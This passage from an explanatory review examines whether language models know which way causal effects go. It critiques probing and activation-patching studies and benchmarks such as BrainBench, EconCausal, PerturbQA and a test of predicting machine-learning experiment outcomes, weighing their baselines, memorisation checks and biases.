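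The probe and the models also seem to have had different tasks. An accuracy of 99.4% is impossible on 80 questions, where a single mistake gives 98.75%. It fits 159 correct out of 160, which would be the 80 questions plus their 80 reversed partners. The probe was probably distinguishing the original questions from the reversed ones, while the models' Yes/No answers were marked against CLadder's answers, which often depend on the sign of an effect. If so, the gap between 97% and 50% does not show that the models had the right answers and failed to express them. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is "partly confounded with question format".

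The shuffled-label control doesn't remove this concern. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that such controls are needed because a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. Ding and Zhang gave each cause-and-effect topic a random label and trained new probes to predict it. These probes averaged 64% to 69%, about 30 points below the probes trained on the real labels. They beat 50% because 13 of the 31 topics appeared in both training and testing; remembering those and guessing the rest would give about 71%. But each question and its reversed partner had the same random label, so the control could detect a probe that recognised topics but not one that recognised which way round the question was.

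The wording controls are better designed. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe still accepted descriptions of real effects after causal verbs were removed, and adding "a causes b" against the evidence did not make it accept a false effect. Ding and Zhang also wrote six kinds of problem, including ones in which two things only occur together or share a cause. The probe and the model's Yes/No answers were both right on all of them, so the test that best supports the probe shows no gap between the two.

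When the researchers left two of these kinds of problem out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one fell to 8%, although the model still answered every question correctly. A probe can evidently miss information that a model has. Probes also transferred poorly between phrasings of the questions. Five probes for Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on one phrasing, averaged only 67% accuracy on the other four.

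### Erasing and replacing activations

Changing the activations gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses what a probe can read. Ding and Zhang did this in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. From the differences between paired questions, they calculated the single line, v, along which the activations differed most. They then erased it by subtracting each activation's component along that line:

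h_new = h − (v · h)v

The test measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed between the two questions in each of 30 pairs. Erasing the line reduced this difference by 96%. Erasing a line calculated from CLadder's nonsense stories reduced it by 32%, and erasing a random line had almost no effect.

The model's predictions clearly depended on this line, but a large drop was likely because the test erases the main difference between two sets of activations just before the model turns them into predictions. The line is also different from the one the probe used. LEACE, a method that tries to remove everything a linear probe could use to predict the label, reduced the difference by only 22%. Most of what distinguished the predictions therefore seems to be something a linear probe could not use to predict the label.

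Next, the researchers shifted the activations along the line, changing nothing else. Even a large shift changed accuracy on the 80 questions only from 50.0% to 48.7%. Accuracy is a poor measure of the effect, since a shift towards Yes would correct some answers and spoil others, but the share of Yes answers also changed little, from 67.5% to 71.3%. With so few questions, the test could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

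Finally, for the 42 questions the model had answered wrongly, they replaced all the last-token activations with those from a commonsense question it had answered correctly.

| Replacement | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| The question's own activations | 0 of 42 |
| Average difference between the matched questions added | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Activations from a random question | 13 of 42 (31%) |
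| Activations from a matched commonsense question | 24 of 42 (57%) |

Ding and Zhang interpret the 57% as evidence that the replaced activations carry information that can correct the answer. But after the last layer, the model uses only the last token's activations to choose its next word. Replacing all of those activations should make it give the other question's answer, whatever the original question was. The 24 corrections would then be the cases in which the two questions had the same correct answer. Random Yes/No matches would produce about 21, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model had the right answer to the original question. Replacing activations in an earlier layer, where the model still has processing to do, would be more informative.

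### When the answer format changes

In the later experiments, the models could often say which of two things caused the other if the question was in a suitable format. Qwen2.5-7B was right only 26% of the time when it had to answer Yes or No to whether *c* caused *e*, but 99% of the time when it chose between "*c* causes *e*" and "*e* causes *c*", labelled A and B.

The correct option seems to have always been A, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. But a tendency to choose A probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the same model chose A only about 38% of the time in a separate test where A meant "Yes, *c* causes *e*" and B meant "No, *c* does not cause *e*".

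The two answers may not conflict. In CLadder's story about swimming and exam scores, a model that relied on ordinary knowledge could answer No to whether swimming causes good scores, and still choose swimming as the cause in the A/B question, because the only other option is that good scores cause the ability to swim. The A/B question also leaves out the sign of the effect, so the 99% can't show whether the model knew if swimming raised or lowered the scores in the story.

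### From readable information to knowledge

In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (July 2026), Kong and Li compared a probe with a model's answers more fairly. Each of their 49 pairs combines the same evidence with two different causal questions. For example, some schools in a study followed similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a programme began. This supports comparing their later sixth-grade results but doesn't bear on ninth-grade ones. The system has to decide whether the evidence favours the claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns a different question.

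A linear probe got both questions right in 18 to 21 pairs, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe got 21 pairs right, while taking the model's highest-scoring answer directly got only four. Since the evidence is the same in both questions, a probe that reacted only to favourable or unfavourable wording would have got no pairs right.

Part of that advantage came from training. The probe had learned from 144 labelled examples, while the model had to answer without any. When Kong and Li trained a classifier on only the model's scores for the four options, it got eight pairs right. A probe's accuracy also depends on its settings. Choosing one of them differently raised the result for another model, Qwen3-8B, from 21 pairs to 29. Kong and Li caution that their result doesn't show that a model uses the information when it answers.

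A model's activations can contain information about the correct answer even when the model answers incorrectly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to report the correct value from about 50 candidates. When the model was wrong, a probe of its activations identified the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With so many candidates, the probe could not have done this just by reversing the model's answer, as it could on a yes-or-no question.

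A probe may read features that have little influence on what the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into features, then ranked them by how much a true-or-false probe used them and by how much they affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off the features they shared changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features used only by the probe and 1% for random features. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that probes in Qwen3 14B could often recover which category something belonged to, but changing what the probes read gave little control over the model's predictions.

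Probes for truth can also respond to text that should make no difference. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how much a related sentence placed before a statement changed the probe's estimate that the statement was true. For probes trained on statements alone, an unrelated sentence often changed the estimate about as much as a related one. Training the probes with relevant sentences present reduced the problem but did not remove it. A test of direction could use the same control and check whether an unrelated remark about football results changes the probe's answer about damp pavements.

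A probe also needs a control for the word that reverses the meaning. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) compared harmful statements with their negations, then replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". This worsened the results in models whose activations had consistently distinguished the statements, as expected if the probe depended on the meaning of "not" rather than just on an extra word. Replacing "less" with a meaningless word would test a direction probe in the same way.

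Schouten and colleagues also found some evidence that models use the information these probes read. They shifted only the activations for a supporting sentence towards "false". The probe's estimate for the statement that followed fell by up to about ten percentage points, so the model had carried the change forward. They measured this with the probe, not the model's answers. A stronger test for a flipped pair would change only the activations that represent the sign of the influence. If the model combines that sign with the direction word, its answers about more rain and less rain should both reverse.

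## Predicting the direction of real research findings

A language model's training text probably includes many statements that rain makes pavements damper, so the model may need little more than memory to answer a question about it correctly. But the model can't have memorized the result of an experiment that was run after that text was written. Experts may disagree about what to expect, and the direction of the effect may depend on who or what the researchers study. Predicting new findings is therefore a harder test of whether a model knows which way effects go.

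The test works only if the findings are new to the model. A paper may circulate as a draft for years before a journal publishes it, and the model may have trained on the draft. A model can also score well by always predicting the more common direction. Descriptions of studies contain clues about the direction too, since researchers who give a drug to depressed patients presumably hope to reduce depression.

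### BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced an early test of this kind, called BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Neuroscientists rewrote the results in 200 abstracts from papers published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, leaving the background and methods unchanged. Some changes reversed a direction, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases", and others swapped the roles of two brain regions. The task was to tell the original abstract from the altered one.

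The models did not answer in words. The researchers calculated each model's perplexity for both versions, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each abstract raised the human score to 66.2%. Guessing or always choosing the first abstract would score 50%. The models' 81.4% covers swapped brain regions and other changes as well as changes in direction.

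A model could gain a little by preferring common wording, for instance if neuroscientists report increases more often than decreases. To test this, Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences that contained altered results. The models did much worse, so familiar phrases in those sentences can't explain most of their score on full abstracts. But the rest of the abstract contains other clues. An altered result may fit poorly with the conclusion, despite the researchers' efforts to keep each version coherent. The opening sentences may also hint at the result, because authors write them after they know how the study turned out.

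To look for memorised abstracts, the researchers compared each text's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but has low perplexity has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. This evidence is limited because the method was poor at separating articles that some of the models had trained on from articles they had not, and it may miss a paper that appeared only once in a model's training data. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although drafts of the early papers were more likely to be in their training data.

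The most convincing check used models that could not have seen the abstracts. Luo and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small and by then old design, from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The smallest version scored 63%, and the largest scored 72%, which is above the human average.

Nobody has tried flipped questions on BrainBench. Its altered abstracts reverse the result but describe the same experiment. A flipped version would also change the experiment, for example by replacing a drug that blocks a receptor with one that activates it, to test whether the model then picks the opposite result.

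### Reading the papers backwards

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with every text reversed letter by letter. The models trained on reversed text predicted their text less well than the ordinary models did, but they chose the right BrainBench abstract at least as often. Across all three model sizes combined, their scores were slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance.

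A model trained this way reads the conclusion first, then the results, and only then the methods. It can't predict a result from the method, because it has not reached the method yet. It can still recognise an unlikely combination, since

P(method) × P(result given method) = P(result) × P(method given result)

Both sides equal the probability of the method and the result occurring together, so a model that has learned which methods and results go together can identify the altered abstract by predicting the result from the method or the method from the result.

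Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that these models are general pattern learners, and they warn against treating success on such tasks as evidence of human-like processing. The result suggests that the ability to predict an effect's direction comes from associations across thousands of papers and does not require working forward from cause to effect. Those associations may still include correct information about whether something increases or decreases. Someone who knows that sedatives slow people's reactions can use that fact whether the sedative or the slow reaction is mentioned first.

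### EconCausal

Predicting economic effects is also difficult because the same policy can have opposite effects in different places. For *EconCausal*, researchers collected effects from working papers that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and extracted pairs of treatments and outcomes, with the sign of each effect. The researchers kept the pairs it found at least twice. Three other models then checked them, which removed another 27.3%. The October 2026 version has 10,490 effects from 2,595 papers. Before the final check, three economists rated a sample of 206 effects and considered about 98% of the signs mostly or clearly correct.

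The simplest task gives a model a treatment, an outcome and a short description of the setting, such as a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession. The model labels the effect positive, negative, none or mixed. Nineteen models averaged 69.0% on 947 economics questions and 67.5% on 860 finance questions. The best scores were 83.9% in economics, by Gemini 3 Flash, and 83.1% in finance, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

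Always giving the most common answer, probably "positive", would be correct for about 57% of the economics questions and 56% of the finance questions. This estimate is based on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, which scored 57.0% and 56.2%. Its breakdown across the four answers is almost exactly what a model would get by always giving the same one. The average model scored only about 12 points higher than this constant guess, and two of the Llama models scored lower.

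Much of the models' remaining success comes from general expectations about the treatment and outcome. On 273 questions from a second task, they averaged 68.0% without a description of the setting and 73.6% with one.

The researchers don't appear to have tried flipped wordings. Flipping the treatment would be risky, because a cut in the minimum wage is a different event from a rise, and the study behind the question may have observed only rises. It is safer to replace the outcome with its opposite, such as air pollution for air quality. For a fixed group of people, a tester could ask about the number without a job instead of the number employed.

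### When a related study has a different sign

In the second task, a model also sees the result of a related study. One question pairs a field experiment on insurance subsidies for farmers in China with a study of a subsidised American health insurance exchange. In 291 of the 415 pairs, both studies found the same sign, so copying the related study's sign would score 70.12%.

The researchers compared the models' accuracy with a related example, with an unrelated one and with none.

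| What the model saw | Same sign (291) | Different sign (124) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 83.3% | 55.8% | 75.1% |
| An unrelated finding | 79.4% | 51.8% | 71.2% |
| A related finding | 87.7% | 44.27% | 74.8% |
| (Copying the related finding) | 100% | 0% | 70.1% |

(The 71.2% comes from averaging the two groups in proportion to their size.)

The example explains only part of the low 44.27% accuracy, since these questions are harder anyway. The models scored only 55.8% on them without an example, and in 74 of the 124, at least one of the two studies found no significant effect or a mixed one. The example still lowered accuracy by about 12 points on this group, and by 17 points on the 50 pairs in which one study found an increase and the other a decrease.

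Using the example is reasonable, because its sign is correct 70% of the time. A forecaster who combined it sensibly with other knowledge should have become more accurate overall, but the average model did not. The example moved answers towards its own sign without making models better at telling when that sign applied. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a clear exception, scoring 90.6% overall and 80.6% when the example's sign differed from the correct one.

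The researchers then gave the example study a false sign. Each pair appeared three times, once with each wrong sign, while the correct answer stayed the same. A model that ignored the false sign would give the same answer all three times, but the models' answers varied in 48.8% of cases. Average accuracy fell to 58.7%. A model that always copied the false sign would score only 10%, because that sign matches the correct answer only in one of the three versions of the 124 pairs with different signs.

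This test partly measures how much the models rely on the sign stated in the question, since nobody told them it might be false. Three economists also relied on it. They answered ten of these questions each and got 23.3% right overall, while the commercial models averaged 50.3% on the same questions.

### Effects that a study did not find

Across all the tasks, the models correctly predicted 77.6% of positive effects and 64.0% of negative ones, but only 19.16% of null effects, where the study found nothing statistically significant. A model choosing at random among the four answers would get 25% of the null effects right.

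Models may infer effects where none exist, but null results are also unusually hard to predict. A study can miss a real effect because it had too few participants, so a model that predicts a small increase could be right about the effect and still be marked wrong. To predict "none", it would need to account for the study's size and noise as well as the effect. Null effects are also rare in this test, so a model that seldom predicts them loses few marks overall.

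### Did the models remember the papers?

*EconCausal* tested whether each model could identify the papers behind 68 questions that left out the authors, title and journal. On average, the commercial models correctly gave the title, an author and the journal for 22.7% of the questions, and the open models for 0.6%. Within each model, recognising a paper was not reliably associated with getting the sign of the paper's effect right.

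Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 77.9% of the papers and Gemini 3 Flash 58.8%, far more than most of the other models. These two also had the highest scores for predicting signs. General ability could explain both results, but so could memory. Comparing recognised and unrecognised papers within each model involves too few cases to tell which, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to recognise only 15 papers. A model may also remember a finding without remembering its source.

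Newer papers give better evidence of whether the models rely on memory. On 101 pairs in which the second study appeared after August 2025, the 19 models averaged 72.2%, compared with 74.8% on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.6% to 82.2%. Memory may not be the cause of the drop, because the two sets also differ in other ways, but the score of a model that relied mostly on memory should have fallen much further.

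The check for wording clues is less informative. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the sign from the words in the question. Its best scores were 46.5% in economics and 47.3% in finance, about ten points lower than always giving the most common answer. The researchers take these scores as evidence that simple word cues don't explain the models' success, but they tuned the classifier on a measure that rewards attention to rare answers, which may have made it look worse. A classifier tuned for accuracy would better show how well the wording predicts the sign.

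### Leanings in economic predictions

Lee and colleagues used the same data to study ideological bias and found that models do better when the result matches what supporters of government intervention would expect. Always choosing the interventionist sign would score 57.7% on their 878 cases, compared with about 66% for the average model.

The free-market cases might have been harder. To check, the researchers had a model rate the difficulty of each case and matched 352 cases of each kind by difficulty and topic. Accuracy was 69.0% for the interventionist cases and 59.5% for the free-market ones, almost the same gap as before. This check depends on the model's difficulty ratings being accurate.

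Part of the leaning could accurately reflect what economists tend to find. Of the predictions that matched one of the two expected signs, 59.5% matched the interventionist one, close to the 57.7% of actual results that matched it.

Training models to follow instructions seems to strengthen the pattern in some of them. After this training, the gap between the two kinds of case grew from 9.9 to 20.3 points in Qwen3-8B and from 11.5 to 16.4 points in Qwen3-14B. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on the free-market cases, so learning from economic writing does not inevitably produce the leaning.

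The gap remained across five versions of the instructions, but none of them seems to have flipped the question. A flipped question, such as one about job losses instead of employment, would help to distinguish a leaning towards intervention from a preference for the answer "positive".

### Genes that respond to other genes

Laboratory work on cells provides far more effects with a known direction than economics journals do. In the experiments behind PerturbQA, biologists turned down one gene at a time with CRISPR interference and measured the activity of thousands of others. Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language*, turned the results into two kinds of question. The first is whether turning down one gene changes the activity of another. The second, used only when there was a change, is whether the activity went up or down.

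A model probably could not have memorised the answers, because only about 3% of the gene pairs in the test physically interact, according to biological databases, and only about 20% share any description there. Wu and colleagues also kept all the results for each turned-down gene together, in either the training set or the test set. They found that existing methods did poorly. Their own method, which gave an 8-billion-parameter language model summaries of both genes and the results of related experiments, matched or beat the others.

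Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S1Pert*, built a successor for the same four kinds of human cell. Their system uses a language model to turn descriptions of the two genes into numbers, then trains a small network to predict up, down or unchanged. The table's score for always choosing the most common answer is calculated from their data. PerturbQA labels its results differently, so its figures may differ.

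| Cells | Direction only, for genes that changed | Up, down or unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| HepG2 | 61.8% (always down) | 40.3% (always unchanged) |
| Jurkat | 63.0% (always down) | 79.5% (always unchanged) |
| RPE1 | 72.1% (always down) | 42.9% (always unchanged) |
| K562 | 54.6% (always up) | 74.2% (always unchanged) |

Because of this imbalance, Sheng and colleagues report the average of the accuracies for the three answers, so always giving the same answer scores 33.3% for every kind of cell. S1Pert scored between 69.8% and 85.1%.

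Some genes become more active after almost any disturbance, so a system can take a subtler shortcut and predict their direction without considering which gene the biologists turned down. Sheng and colleagues tested a baseline that used only the measured gene's past responses. It scored 0.738 on macro-F1, a combined measure that weights the three answers equally, while S1Pert scored 0.774.

They then compared pairs of experiments on the same measured gene, one that raised the gene's activity and one that lowered it. S1Pert ranked them correctly 69.7% of the time. The baseline and ALIGNED, the strongest earlier system, did no better than chance (50%), although ALIGNED's overall score was 0.715. A researcher looking only at the overall scores would have thought that all three had similar knowledge.

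This comparison works much like a flipped pair, because changing the cause reverses the answer while the outcome stays the same. It also detects systems that give the usual direction whatever the question, which is the equivalent of the more-with-more rule.

A similar caution applies to S1Pert itself. When the researchers replaced the turned-down gene with a random one in the K562 questions, its score fell only from 0.769 to 0.703. S1Pert uses the identity of the gene, but most of its score doesn't depend on having the right one.

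Neither test has a true flipped version. CRISPR interference only turns genes down, so the data contain no matching experiments in which biologists turned the same genes up.

Sheng and colleagues label a gene unchanged only when the data show that any change was smaller than a factor of 1.2, and they leave out unclear cases. They took 76,047 changes that they could detect in two-thirds of the K562 cells and looked for them again in the remaining third, where they missed 67.4% of them. The usual rule would have labelled the genes in those missed cases unchanged. Some of the null effects in *EconCausal* may also be undetected effects.

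### Machine-learning experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested newer models on experiments that the researchers ran themselves. The experiments were changes to programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Three models proposed 288 changes, half meant to improve the program's score and half meant to worsen it. Excluding failures left 269 results. The researchers then gave five models each program, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score.

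| Model | Correct direction | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

R² measures how closely the predicted changes follow the actual ones, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect straight line. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, when the actual change rises by one unit. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 got most directions right but were poor at predicting which changes would matter most.

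Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates the size of changes. This is partly a result of good forecasting, because a forecaster who is unsure should predict something closer to the average. If predictions are right on average, their slope equals their R². Opus 5.5's slope (0.61) is higher than its R² (0.49), which implies that its predictions were slightly too extreme by that standard. When it predicted a large change, the actual change was typically about 80% as large (0.49 ÷ 0.61).

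About 43% of the changes improved the score, so always predicting a worse score would be right at most 57% of the time. If a model could tell from the description whether the proposer wanted to help or harm the program, it could predict that result and be right up to 74% of the time, more often than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The researchers told the proposers to write every idea as a sincere suggestion with no hint of the expected direction, but they don't report testing whether a reader could still guess it.

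The models' training data can't have included the exact results, because nobody had run these experiments before. It could have included advice about the competitions, since all eight are old and public. The models may also have made some predictions by working out what a change would do. For example, one program predicted whether a request for free pizza succeeded, and the proposed change was to tell it whether the giver's username was known. A known giver presumably means that somebody sent the pizza. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a very large improvement, and Kimi K3 predicted a decline.

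Chance accounts for some of the mistakes. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and many of the changes had tiny effects that a second run might reverse. All five models were more accurate when the researchers left out the smallest changes.

Bansal and colleagues did not try flipped questions, although their data would make it unusually easy. For every experiment, they have the program and its score before and after the change. A tester could present the later program as the starting point and ask what happens if someone undoes the change. The correct direction would reverse, and the tester would not have to run a new experiment or assume that the effect is symmetrical.
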